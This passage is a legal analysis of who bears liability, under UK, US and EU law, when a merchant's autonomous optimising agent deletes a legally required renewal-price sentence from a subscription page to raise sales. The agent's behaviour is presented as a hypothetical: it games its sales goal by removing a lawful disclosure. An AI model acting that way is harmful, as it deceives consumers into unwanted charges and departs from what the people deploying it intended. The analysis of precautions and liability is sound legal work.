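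Merely blaming the software would hurt the merchant's case. According to Lord Diplock, a business that cannot identify whose lapse caused the offence has shown a defect in its system for allocating responsibility. A merchant that doesn't know who was in charge of the agent's permissions has come close to admitting that it did not exercise due diligence.

A company with a similar system also cannot count on the outcome in *Tesco*, because whether precautions were adequate is a question of fact in each case. Oxfordshire County Council's guide to consumer law cases, *Examples of previous court cases*, advises readers to look for common principles and not to rely on any single decision.

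### Proceedings that the UK defence does not cover

The section 238 defence applies only to certain criminal offences. These include misleading omissions and leaving material information out of an invitation to purchase, which are the most likely charges over the $39 page. A conviction can lead to a fine or, for an individual, up to two years in prison.

The defence does not cover the separate offence of knowingly or recklessly breaching the requirements of professional diligence, which is roughly the skill and care that consumers can expect from an honest business. Under section 237, a trader who fails to consider whether its conduct meets that standard counts as reckless, even if it had no reason to suspect a problem. A merchant that never thought about what its agent might do to legal wording therefore runs some risk of prosecution for this offence too, if the deletion was likely to change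 the average consumer's decision.

The larger gap is in civil enforcement. Under Part 3 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA can fine a merchant without prosecuting it if, among other conditions, the practice harms the collective interests of consumers and has a connection with the UK. A merchant facing such a fine cannot use the section 238 defence, which is available only to someone charged with an offence. The defence would not defeat a buyer's civil claim either. Lord Morris noted in *Tesco* that employers ordinarily answer for their employees' acts in the civil courts, but generally not in the criminal courts.

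If a merchant has good evidence of its precautions, an authority that expects to lose a prosecution can choose civil enforcement instead. This makes the defence much less useful than it looks. The CMA may then impose a smaller fine or take no action because of the evidence, but the merchant has no statutory right to either outcome.

### Whether a profitable deletion is an "error"

The US Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit, has a more specific defence. The Act would not ordinarily apply to the $39 subscription, because the buyer is not borrowing money. It could apply to a furniture shop that lends customers the price of a sofa, if its agent deletes the annual percentage rate from the page where they accept the loan.

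Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liability* (2011), a lender avoids liability if it shows that the violation was unintentional, that it resulted from a "bona fide error", and that the lender maintained "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid any such error". The statute's examples include clerical errors, printing errors, and "computer malfunction and programing". A mistake about what the law requires does not qualify, so the lender could not use this defense if an employee left the interest rate unlocked because he thought showing it was optional.

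The defence applies to civil actions under that section and to claims to cancel a loan. A later copy of the statute, in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade*, contains the same list of examples.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which regulates recurring debits from bank accounts, contains a similar defence. The defence could matter in the $39 example if a buyer paid by debit card and argued that she never properly authorised the monthly payments.

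The deletion was arguably not an error, because the agent was told to find the page that sold best and did so without malfunctioning. An older North Carolina ruling, *Arnold R. Lowery, and Sonja Lowery v. Finance America Corporation*, limited the defence to clerical errors, arithmetical mistakes and similar slips.

Ordinary mistakes can also hurt the business that makes them. In a case before the bankruptcy judge Altenberger, a lender had disclosed a rate of 14% instead of 13.49% because its computer had the wrong repayment period, which made the loan look more expensive than it was. But if an agent keeps only the changes that raise sales, its "errors" will mostly favour the merchant.

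The opposing argument relies on the word "programing". A faulty program usually follows its code exactly, and the error is that the code does not match what the owner wanted. The furniture shop wanted more sales from lawful pages, but the goal it gave its agent left out the word "lawful". Because the statute lists programming alongside malfunction, the defence can presumably apply even when the computer has not broken down. The list is also expressly non-exhaustive.

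The second argument seems stronger if the shop had tried to stop the agent from deleting the interest rate, because its instructions then show that it didn't want the deletion. If the shop set no limits at all, the deletion was a predictable result of its own settings and is harder to call an error.

Courts may decide most cases on the requirement for procedures, without having to define "error". US Legal's *Additional Defenses against Civil Actions* warns that a bank may struggle to prove a violation was unintentional without explicit evidence of an internal controls programme. A shop that let the agent publish without any check on legal wording would have no such evidence.

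### Good faith in California

California's renewal law has a defence that applies to the $39 subscription. Under *Business and Professions Code section 17604*, a business that "complies with the provisions of this article in good faith" is not subject to civil remedies.

Read literally, the defence protects only businesses that comply, and they do not need it. A merchant would argue that the legislature must have meant to protect others too, such as businesses that honestly tried to comply and failed. A buyer would answer that "complies" cannot mean "tries to comply", and that a page without the renewal terms does not comply, whatever the merchant intended.

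Even on the merchant's reading, good faith probably requires some effort. A merchant that locked the sentence and tested the lock can say it was trying to comply. That is a stronger claim than not meaning to break the law, which is all a merchant can say if it let the agent edit the page without restrictions.

It is also unclear whether the defence would protect the merchant from the rule that treats goods sent without proper consent as a gift. The merchant would have to persuade a court that this rule is a "civil remedy". A merchant that failed to do so could escape penalties but still be unable to charge for the goods.

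### What the FTC must show about knowledge

The FTC can obtain civil penalties under ROSCA only if the merchant actually knew, or objective circumstances fairly imply that it knew, that the conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. This requirement comes from section 5(m)(1)(A) of the FTC Act.

A merchant that wrote a renewal sentence to comply with ROSCA can hardly claim it did not know about the law. It could more plausibly argue that it did not know the agent had deleted the sentence. The FTC would then look for circumstances that should have made the deletion obvious, such as a report listing the deleted sentence or repeated complaints from customers surprised by the first $39 charge.

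The agent's log records the deletion immediately, but treating unread data as the merchant's knowledge would stretch the meaning of "actual knowledge". Implied knowledge is more plausible if the deletion appeared on a dashboard that the employee opened every day, as the reasoning in *Bockhorst* suggests. A merchant that avoided the dashboard so it could deny knowledge would probably do no better.

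### What reasonable precautions would be

None of these rules lists precautions for optimising agents, but Lord Diplock's approach in *Tesco* is a useful starting point. What a court can reasonably expect depends on the seriousness of the harm, the nature of the business, and the cost and practicality of the precaution. A missing renewal sentence can cost each buyer $39 a month, and most precautions against it are cheap.

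The obvious precaution is to lock the legally required sentence so that the agent cannot change or delete it. If this takes a developer an hour, a merchant would struggle to explain why it was unreasonable to expect. The merchant should also test the lock instead of relying on the vendor's assurance that it works, by asking the agent to shorten a copy of the page and checking that the sentence is still there.

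Approval before publication catches changes that a lock does not cover, such as a new page or smaller type. But Clement's "All special offers O.K." shows how easily approval becomes a formality. A person who approves variants should see the deleted words, not just the new page and its predicted sales. A merchant with hundreds of variants could reserve approval for those that affect prices, payment or cancellation. Ashurst's *Free agent?*, a law firm's commentary, reports that a CMA policy paper recommends mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions. The policy paper's example is an agent that shops for a consumer, but the advice can reasonably be extended to a merchant's agent.

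Locks and human reviewers both fail occasionally, so the merchant also needs an automatic check that opens the live page as a buyer would see it and looks for the required wording. Running the check more often reduces the number of orders affected. Suppose the $39 page has 2,000 visitors a day, all of them see the version without the sentence, and 4.6% of them buy, which makes 92 orders a day. Up to 644 orders could be placed before a weekly check found the problem, compared with 92 for a daily check and about four for an hourly one.

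These figures hold only if somebody acts at once. The check should therefore alert a named person with authority to restore the page, or a substitute on nights and holidays. Better still, the system could automatically restore the last version that passed the check. A false alarm might then lose the merchant a few sales, but that loss is small compared with even one day of defective orders.

Written records matter too, because the merchant must prove most of these defences. According to Ashurst, the policy paper's safeguards include audit logs that show rapid intervention.

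### Two merchants

Two hypothetical merchants both sell the $39 subscription. The careful merchant locked the renewal sentence, tested the lock, and ran an hourly check. A faulty update from the vendor then hid the sentence on certain phones, which a quarter of visitors used. The check examined only the desktop page, so the merchant took three days to discover the problem, and 69 people ordered in that time without seeing the sentence. The careless merchant switched on unattended publishing, left everything unlocked, and never looked at the page. All 2,760 of its buyers ordered without seeing the sentence.

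| Proceeding | Careful merchant | Careless merchant |
|---|---|---|
| UK prosecution for the omission | Reasonable prospect of a defence | No realistic defence |
| CMA fine | No due-diligence defence, but care may reduce the fine | No due-diligence defence |
| Truth in Lending claim, if the sale involved credit | Good chance of showing a bona fide error | Fails for lack of procedures |
| California renewal law | Arguable good faith | Weak claim of good faith |
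| FTC civil penalty | Knowledge hard to prove | Knowledge possibly implied |
| FTC claim for refunds under ROSCA | Care is no defence | Care is no defence |

The careful merchant's defence could fail, because UK law requires "all" reasonable precautions. A prosecutor would say that checking the phone version was an obvious one, since many people shop on their phones. The merchant could reply that it had tested phones before launch and that the vendor gave no warning of the update. A court might accept this the first time, but the argument would be much weaker if the same fault happened again a month later and the merchant was still checking only the desktop page.

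A careless merchant can prove that it did not know about the deletion, which may help it defend against a civil penalty until complaints arrive. But where the merchant has to prove that it took care, not knowing about the deletion is evidence against it.

### After an alert

An alert changes the position of both merchants, because an accidental deletion becomes one the merchant has allowed to continue. In the UK, Lord Diplock's description of the permitted causes no longer fits once the merchant knows that the sentence is missing. The merchant needs a reasonable time to react, perhaps an hour on a working day, but it cannot leave the page up until the end of the month just because sales are good. The CMA warns that a business may break the law if it does not correct an agent quickly.

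Suppose the careless merchant's split test takes 10 days, after which the shorter page is shown to all 2,000 daily visitors for 25 days. Five days into that period, a customer emails to ask why the page does not mention the price after the trial. By then, 920 people have ordered, 460 during the test and 5 × 92 = 460 since. Restoring the sentence that day would prevent the remaining 1,840 defective orders.

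It may also be able to protect the 920 people who have already ordered. If the free trial lasts 30 days, none of them has paid yet. An email stating the price would help them but might come too late to satisfy ROSCA, because they have already given their card details. The safer course is to let the trials end without charging anyone and invite the buyers to order again from the corrected page. This would cost the merchant at most 920 × $39 = $35,880 in the first month.

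If the merchant ignores the email, its knowledge matters for the earlier orders as well as the later ones, because ROSCA prohibits the charge and every charge in this example comes after the email. The merchant would be charging all 2,760 buyers after a customer had told it about the missing price, including the 920 who ordered before it knew. In a UK prosecution for what the page omitted, a merchant that had taken proper precautions could still defend the period before the email.

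Under the Truth in Lending Act, a lender can avoid liability for an error if, within 60 days of discovering it, the lender notifies the customer and adjusts the account so that she pays no more than the charge it actually disclosed. The lender must do both before she sues or gives written notice of the error, so a prompt written complaint can end this option on the first day. The correction may also be expensive. If the furniture shop's page disclosed no interest, the shop might have to give up the interest on the loan.

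A merchant is safer with alerts, even though it could be blamed for ignoring one. Without them, it would lose its best evidence of due diligence in the UK and of proper procedures under the Truth in Lending Act. It would also eventually learn of the deletion from customers' complaints, probably after the first charges had gone through.

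## When the agent's vendor answers to consumers and regulators

A buyer or regulator normally starts with the merchant, which made the sale and took the money. But the vendor becomes a more attractive target if the merchant in the $39 example is bankrupt by the time anyone complains, or if the same agent deleted renewal terms for 50 other merchants.

The vendor is harder to hold liable than the merchant. ROSCA forbids charging a consumer without the required disclosures, but the vendor charges only the merchant. Most other US rules require proof that the vendor knew about the deception, supplied the material for it or acted for the merchant. The cases below all concern other products and apply to optimising agents only by analogy.

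### Rytr and the tools of deception

Under the US doctrine of means and instrumentalities, a company breaks section 5 of the FTC Act if it gives others the tools to deceive the public, even if it never deals with consumers itself. The FTC applied this doctrine to generative AI in its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant.

Rytr's software could write 43 kinds of text, including customer reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, published in September 2024, one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the software produced a review in which a delighted dog owner said their pet smelled better and shed less. Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and that one had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

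Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 banned it from selling any service dedicated to or advertised as generating reviews. The order runs for at least 20 years. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

A year later Ferguson was chairman, and the FTC cancelled the ban. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency concluded that its own complaint had never described a violation. It listed three situations in which the doctrine may apply, and found that Rytr's case fitted none of them:

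- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material. The complaint alleged only that customers might have used Rytr's tool to create such material.
- The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's tool could also help an honest customer draft a review.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break section 5. Some users generated thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew anyone had used them to deceive.

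Much of the difficulty was that nobody had shown what happened to the reviews Rytr's software wrote. The law firm Kelley Drye notes in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* that the complaint contained no evidence that anyone used a fake review. The FTC relied on usage records and on text that its own investigators had generated. Holyoak stressed that users could review and modify a draft, and had to copy and paste it themselves.

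An optimising agent publishes the page itself and counts the orders that follow, so the evidence has no such gap. In the $39 example, the FTC could show that 2,760 people ordered from a page that lacked the renewal sentence.

Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* interprets the reversal as a shift from pursuing the technology to pursuing people who publish fake reviews. In Rytr's case, this moved attention from the vendor to its customers. The shift gives less protection to the vendor of an optimising agent, because the vendor's software also publishes the text, although the merchant switched it on.

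Neither Rytr decision binds a court, and the FTC could change its mind again. It wrote that there are "at least" three situations in which a supplier can be liable, so it could recognize a fourth. But for now, it is unlikely to sue a vendor merely because an agent could delete required text. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* concludes that a supplier is liable only if it knows or has reason to know of the unlawful use. That is slightly too narrow, because the FTC's list also includes deceptive material and inherently deceptive products.

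An optimising agent can test headlines, colours and photographs without misleading anyone, so it is not inherently deceptive. A vendor that sold a setting called "hide recurring price" would be in a worse position, because it is hard to think of an honest use for that setting on a sign-up page.

### An agent that writes the page itself

The FTC cites the Third Circuit's decision in *The Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963) for the first situation on its list. Regina made floor polishers and vacuum cleaners, and gave retailers "suggested list prices" higher than most shops charged. Retailers printed the list price beside their own lower price, which made an ordinary price look like a bargain.

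Regina helped pay for some of these advertisements, and the federal appeals court held it equally responsible for them. The court also held it liable for those it had not helped pay for, because it had given retailers the means to mislead. The FTC did not have to prove that Regina intended to deceive anyone.

A price list was only one part of the retailers' advertisements, whereas the vendor's agent supplies the whole page, ready to use. If supplying one misleading number is enough for liability, the vendor should also be liable for supplying a misleading page.

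The vendor can reply that Regina knew retailers rarely charged the list price, whereas nobody at the vendor saw the page before it went live. The Third Circuit did not require intent, but the order it upheld covered only prices that Regina knew, or had reason to know, were higher than usual. The vendor could fairly ask for any order against it to be limited in the same way.

The vendor can also rely on the Rytr reversal. Rytr's software invented the dog owner, yet the FTC found no allegation that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material. On that view, the customer creates the text by using the tool, so the merchant in the $39 example created the shorter page. The two dissenters had argued similarly in 2024. According to Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong*, they considered it critical that the defendant itself make a representation, by statement or omission.

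This reply is less convincing when nobody supervises the agent. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, supported the original Rytr order partly because the software added material details unrelated to the user's input. The merchant in the $39 example asked for more orders and never mentioned the renewal sentence, so it contributed even less to the deception than someone who requests a dog shampoo review. A court could decide this point either way, and the present FTC probably would not bring the case.

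The claim is much easier to make if the vendor's staff write part of the material. Suppose they prepare a library of "high-converting" subscription pages, none of which has a place for renewal terms, and the agent chooses from that library. The staff have then written misleading pages and distributed them to merchants, which is close to what Regina did.

### A vendor that has received complaints

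A vendor should worry most about the third situation, in which the supplier knows or has reason to know. The FTC's example is the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963). After a famous Massachusetts watchmaker had stopped making clocks, a new company acquired its name and licensed it to a trader, David Singer, for clocks imported from Germany. Singer recruited local distributors with advertisements that presented the clocks as products of the old firm.

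The licence gave Waltham 50 cents per clock, with a minimum of $50,000 a year, and the right to approve all advertising in advance. Singer's wife testified that they sent proposed advertisements to Waltham and went ahead if they heard nothing back. Waltham's officers knew about many complaints of misrepresentation, but did not cancel the licence until more than two months after the FTC began its case. The court held that the officers "could not sit back and ignore the complaints".

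Suppose a merchant emails the vendor in March to report that the agent has deleted "Renews at $39 a month until you cancel". A support worker apologises and closes the ticket. In May the agent makes the same deletion for another merchant. The FTC could argue that the March email gave the vendor reason to know this would happen.

The vendor would answer that Waltham's complaints were about the licensee whose advertising it had the right to approve, while the March email was about a different customer. The FTC also asks whether the supplier had reason to know that the person it supplied would break the law. One complaint among 2,000 merchants reveals little about the other 1,999. But after 30 complaints about the same failure, the vendor has good reason to think its product will cause more breaches, even if it cannot predict where. Neither *Waltham* nor the Rytr order settles whether that general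 knowledge is enough.

A vendor with records of its agent's edits has a harder time pleading ignorance. Rytr could not necessarily see what its users posted elsewhere, but the vendor of an optimising agent may hold the old and new versions of every page. An engineer could probably search them for deleted sentences containing "renews" or "cancel" in an afternoon. Before the first complaint, the vendor can reasonably say it had no cause to search. If it does not search after that complaint, it looks much like Waltham, which had the right to check Singer's advertising and did not use it.

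The FTC still pursues suppliers in other industries. Mufarrige, who in March 2026 defended the Rytr reversal as a necessary change of course, praised the agency's work against companies that help dishonest merchants collect payments. One of them, Paddle, agreed in June 2025 to pay $5 million over allegations that included facilitating deceptive tech-support schemes.

### Taking part in the deception, or controlling it

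The FTC can also accuse a vendor of deceiving consumers through its own conduct. The main authority is *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. LeadClick managed a network of affiliates, outside marketers who advertised products for its clients. Its largest client, LeanSpa, sold weight-loss products through a "free trial" and then deceptively enrolled customers in automatic billing.

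LeanSpa typically paid LeadClick $35 to $45 for each trial sign-up. LeadClick paid 80% to 90% of this to the affiliate and kept the rest, roughly $3.50 to $9. Some affiliates attracted buyers with fake news sites, where invented reporters claimed to have tested the products.

LeadClick argued that it had not written the fake articles. The court held that a company is liable if it knows about a deception and either participates in it directly or has the authority to control it. The court did not decide whether the FTC Act also covers someone who only aids another company's deception, because it considered LeadClick responsible for its own acts.

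LeadClick's employees did by hand some of what an optimising agent does automatically. One advised an affiliate to stop mentioning acai berry on his page, because pages without the word had brought "a huge increase" in sign-ups. The court counted substantive edits to the fake news pages as part of LeadClick's direct participation. An agent that rewrites and publishes a page does more than suggest edits, and a vendor that runs such an agent on its own servers has difficulty claiming that it took no part.

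Whether the vendor has control is less clear. LeadClick could approve or reject an affiliate's pages, whereas a vendor usually has no contractual right to veto what its customers publish. But it can change the software or switch it off, and if it hosts the agent, a court might well regard that as authority to control the deletion.

Knowledge is again the main obstacle to liability. LeadClick's staff had discussed the fake news sites among themselves and told an affiliate that such pages were "totally fine". If nobody at the vendor has heard about the missing renewal sentence, this test is not met. After a credible complaint, *LeadClick* may put a vendor at greater risk than *Waltham*, because the ruling expressly covers a company that knows of a deception, has the power to stop it and lets it continue.

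Goldman, in *Does the FTC Get a Free Pass From Section 230?*, criticises the *LeadClick* court for relying on *FTC v. Neovi*, an unfairness case, to decide a deception case. Neovi created and delivered cheques for its customers without proper verification, although it had reason to believe that many of them were drawing on accounts without authorisation. If Goldman is right, *LeadClick* is a weaker precedent on deception, but the FTC could then bring an unfairness claim modelled on *Neovi*. Publishing sales pages without checking them for required text is similar to delivering cheques without checking whose account they draw on.

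A vendor might also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. The Second Circuit denied LeadClick this protection. A vendor whose own model wrote the page would probably have an even weaker claim to it.

The district court ordered LeadClick to give up the $11.9 million LeanSpa had paid it. After the Supreme Court's *AMG* ruling, a vendor that breaches section 5 for the first time might face little more than an order to change its product. Such an order could still do a lot of good, because one change to the agent would protect the customers of every merchant that uses it.

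### The vendor as the merchant's legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf and under their control. A program is not an agent in this sense, but the company that supplies it may be.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is the best-known attempt to apply this idea to a software vendor. Employers that used Workday's screening software rejected Derek Mobley's job applications, and he sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but let the case continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates.

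The merchant in the $39 example has also delegated a traditional function, since its marketing staff once decided what the sales page said. But the comparison is limited because *Mobley* depends on the wording of employment statutes. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that the judge accepted the theory under Title VII, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. All three federal laws define an employer to include an employer's agent, so the agent takes on the employer's duties.

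The FTC Act and ROSCA contain no such definition. Under ordinary agency law, an agent is liable for its own wrongs but not usually for breaking a duty that only its principal owes. A principal is also generally liable for what its agent does on its behalf, so calling the vendor an agent might do more to confirm the merchant's liability than to make the vendor liable.

According to O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?*, Workday did not dispute that an agent can be liable when an employer delegates traditional functions to it. That also made the judge's task easier, and a vendor in a consumer case would certainly dispute the point. The law firm adds that the judge seemed troubled by a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool to exclude graduates of historically black colleges, without the employer's knowledge. If the vendor were not liable, perhaps nobody would be. Consumer law has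 less need to hold the vendor liable, because the merchant is often liable even if it knew nothing.

On 22 June 2026, the judge in the Workday case allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). If courts extended that reasoning to consumer law, a California vendor might face its home state's rules over pages it edits for merchants elsewhere. As of July, courts had not yet decided whether Workday is liable (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*).

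Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, proposes a boundary that could be useful outside employment law. It separates vendors that take a substantial part in a decision from those that merely supply a tool, based on how much weight the software's output carries. A company that sells a database without a scoring function falls on the safe side. The vendor of an agent that publishes pages without approval would clearly be taking a substantial part, since the agent's output is the final decision.

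### When a vendor counts as a trader in Europe

EU law gives regulators a more direct route to the vendor. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive defines a trader to include "anyone acting in the name of or on behalf of a trader". A vendor that edits a merchant's live sales page could meet this definition even though it sells nothing to consumers.

If it does, the ban on misleading omissions applies to the vendor itself, and an authority does not have to prove that the vendor knew about the missing text. This makes the authority's case considerably easier to prove than the American cases, where the vendor's knowledge is usually the hardest thing to prove. The authority could order the vendor to stop and, depending on national law, fine it.

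The phrase "on behalf of" is hard to apply to vendors. A vendor has simply sold a product if the merchant runs the program on its own computers, but a vendor that hosts the agent and rewrites the merchant's page every few days looks much more like a marketing agency working for a client. Most subscription software is closer to the hosted arrangement, although the contract may call it a licence.

In *RLvS* (2013), the Court of Justice accepted that the directive can sometimes apply both to a business and to another company that carries out commercial practices on its behalf. But it held that the directive did not apply to the publisher of a free German newspaper that had failed to label sponsored articles as advertising. A vendor that compares itself to that publisher has a weak argument if its agent wrote the page, because the vendor has then done more than publish somebody else's text.

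Subscribers are less likely to get refunds from the vendor. In *Tiketa* (2022), a case about a Lithuanian ticket seller, the Court held that an intermediary can be a trader under the Consumer Rights Directive alongside the business it represents. But Tiketa sold the tickets, and customers knew they were dealing with it. A subscriber to the $39 plan has no contract with the vendor to withdraw from and has probably never heard of it.

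The UK's 2024 Act has a similar definition of a trader. If a UK merchant blames the vendor as part of its due-diligence defence, the vendor can be prosecuted too.

### Carelessness and defective products

A buyer can sue the vendor for negligence without having a contract with it. She might argue that a careful vendor would have locked renewal terms by default, or at least warned merchants that the agent could delete them. In California, Civil Code section 1714.46 would stop the vendor, as the developer, from arguing in its defense that the software acted autonomously.

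The main problem is that her $39 loss is purely financial, meaning she lost money without any injury or damage to property. English courts and most American ones generally do not let a claimant recover this kind of loss in negligence, partly because one careless act can cost a huge number of people money. If the agent caused the same loss at 50 merchants the size of the one in the example, the vendor would face claims for 50 × $107,640 = $5,382,000 for each month of charges, perhaps because of a single programming error.

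The bar on claims for purely financial loss has exceptions, mostly for defendants who had a special relationship with the claimant, as Air Canada did with Moffatt. The vendor had no such relationship with the subscriber, because it gave her no advice and had no dealings with her. Some countries allow more of these claims. French law, for example, has no general bar on them, so a French buyer could succeed if she proved that the vendor was at fault and that its fault caused her loss.

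The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not compensate consumers for an unwanted subscription. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it covers only death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the claimant does not use professionally. The merchant cannot use the directive for its own losses either, because only natural persons can claim.

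The directive could matter if the missing text was a safety warning. Suppose an online grocer's agent deletes "Contains peanuts" from a product page, and a customer with an allergy ends up in hospital. The directive covers this kind of injury, but he would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused his injury. The vendor would point out that the warning also appeared on the packet.

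The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to pursue, for instance by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

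The $39 buyer lost little as a result. An agent that edits sales pages would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The proposal would also have kept national rules on which losses are recoverable, including any bar on claims for purely financial loss.

### Who should bear the risk

A vendor can notice patterns that no single merchant can. Suppose 2,000 merchants, each with one page, use the same agent, and each month it deletes required text from 1% of these pages. Each merchant would have a deletion about once every eight years on average, and might reasonably never think of the risk. The vendor would have about 20 cases a month.

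The vendor can also prevent the problem with less work than the merchants can. If 2,000 merchants each need an hour of a developer's time to lock their renewal terms, that takes 2,000 hours in total. The vendor might need 300 hours to build a lock that recognises such terms and is on by default. Without any liability, the vendor has less reason to do that work, especially if the lock reduces the sales increase it advertises.

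Both consumer groups that commented on Rytr thought the harm was predictable. Consumer Reports (2024) urged the FTC to hold the company accountable because the likely use of its service was to produce misleading reviews on a large scale. The same argument applies less strongly to an agent whose only goal is to get orders, because most of what it does is harmless.

The merchant, however, knows what it charges, where its customers live and whether the checkout page repeats the renewal terms, and the vendor does not. The merchant also chose the goal and received the revenue. If the vendor charges the merchant $500 a month, refunding the first month's $107,640 would cost the vendor about 18 years of those fees. A vendor facing that risk might raise its prices steeply or prevent the agent from changing any sentence that mentions money. Merchants that expected the vendor to pay might also check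 their pages less carefully.

Ferguson objected in the Rytr case that treating a tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud would "turn honest innovators into lawbreakers". In its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association warned of a chilling effect on the whole AI industry and repeated Ferguson's point that the theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, paper and word processors.

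The pencil comparison works fairly well for Rytr, whose users had to decide what to do with each draft, but badly for an optimising agent that picks the words, publishes them and keeps whichever version brings in the most money. The industry's concern about cost is more serious. It is a good argument against making vendors refund every buyer regardless of fault, but a weak one against making them fix a failure that customers have already reported.

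A sensible division of liability would follow what each party can control. The vendor would be responsible for unsafe default settings, faulty locks and complaints it ignored. The merchant would be responsible for failing to identify its own required text, and buyers would still go to the merchant first for refunds. New York's One Fair Price Act would be more lenient with vendors, because its "reckless disregard" test for service providers would cover a vendor that ignored 30 complaints but probably not one that carelessly shipped a faulty lock.

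### Publishing or only recommending

A vendor faces more risk from the same deletion if its agent published the page than if the agent only recommended the change. For example, one vendor's agent might delete the renewal sentence while everyone at the merchant is asleep, whereas another's, like Optimizely's, might only suggest the deletion, which a marketing manager then makes herself.

The second vendor is closer to Rytr, because a person read the output and chose to use it. The vendor has less control over what appears on the page, which matters under *LeadClick*, and under the EU definition it looks more like an adviser than a company acting on the merchant's behalf. If the manager knew that the law required the sentence, her decision may also break the chain of causation in a negligence claim.

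But a human decision does not protect the vendor completely. Regina's retailers decided for themselves whether to print the misleading list prices, and Regina was still liable. So was LeadClick, though its employees often only advised affiliates, who then edited their own pages. A vendor that knows its agent regularly recommends removing renewal terms, and keeps sending the recommendation, would have trouble distinguishing itself from either company.

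Products that ask for one-click approval fall between these two. Much depends on the approval screen, which the vendor designs. If the screen leaves out the deleted sentence, the vendor has little basis for blaming the manager who approved the page. If it shows the sentence in red and warns that the law may require this text, the vendor can much more fairly argue that the manager is responsible for the deletion.

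## When the employee who set up the agent answers personally

If an employee approves a deletion as a manager, or lets the agent publish without approval, outsiders such as regulators and buyers may pursue her as well as the company. The company may also try to recover its own loss from the employee. Outsiders' claims depend mostly on her authority and what she knew, while the company's claim depends mostly on employment law. As with vendors, the decisions below apply only by analogy.

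The employee faces more risk from regulators than from buyers. A buyer has little reason to sue an employee over $39 when the company usually has more money, and the rule barring negligence claims for purely financial loss protects the employee much as it protects the vendor.

### Two owners and a telephone script

The American test for holding individuals personally liable owes much to the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amy Travel Service, Inc* (1989). Thomas McCann and James Weiland owned companies that sold "vacation passports" by telephone for $289 to $329. The sales script suggested that this price covered the whole holiday, but the buyer also had to pay up to the cost of one "full-economy" air fare. The salespeople never stated this fare, which was the most expensive in coach. From Washington to Honolulu it was $1,936, while another travel agent sold a complete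 holiday for two for $1,198.

McCann and Weiland do not seem to have made any sales calls themselves. The trial magistrate still ordered them and their companies to repay $6,629,100, and the appeal court upheld the order. Under its test, the FTC must show that the individual took part directly in the deception or had authority to control it. To make that person repay consumers, it must also prove one of three states of mind:

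- actual knowledge of the misrepresentation
- reckless indifference to whether it was true
- awareness that fraud was highly probable, together with deliberate avoidance of the truth.

The FTC does not have to prove intent to defraud. The owners had written the script, so they knew what it left out. The court thought that even if they had missed the problem in the script, they could hardly have missed the complaints and chargebacks (card payments a bank reverses after the customer disputes them). One bank alone had more than $700,000 in chargebacks. Lawyers had reviewed the script, but the court held that legal advice could not excuse something the owners should have known was wrong.

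An employee who sets up an optimising agent does not write the page, so it is harder to prove she knew the required text was missing. Her position starts to resemble McCann's and Weiland's when the complaints reach her.

Courts still apply the *Amy Travel* test for individual liability, including in ROSCA cases, although *AMG* removed the power the court used to order repayment in *Amy Travel*. Tushnet (2014) explains in *Personal liability for corporate scheme appropriate for repeat offender* that an order to stop the practice is easier to obtain because it does not require proof of knowledge.

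### The Amazon executives

The FTC sued Amazon and three of its executives over the Prime subscription. Five days before the trial, Judge John Chun of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington held that two of the executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, were personally liable to the extent that Amazon was (*Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc*, 2025). He also found that Amazon had broken ROSCA's requirement to disclose terms before obtaining billing information, the rule most relevant to the $39 page.

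Amazon had told the FTC that Lindsay and Ghani were among those "most responsible for any decisions" about enrolment and cancellation. Lindsay knew that changes to a sign-up button had reduced the number of people who joined without consenting. The team that tested Prime's content had told Ghani in a memo that some members had not known they were signing up.

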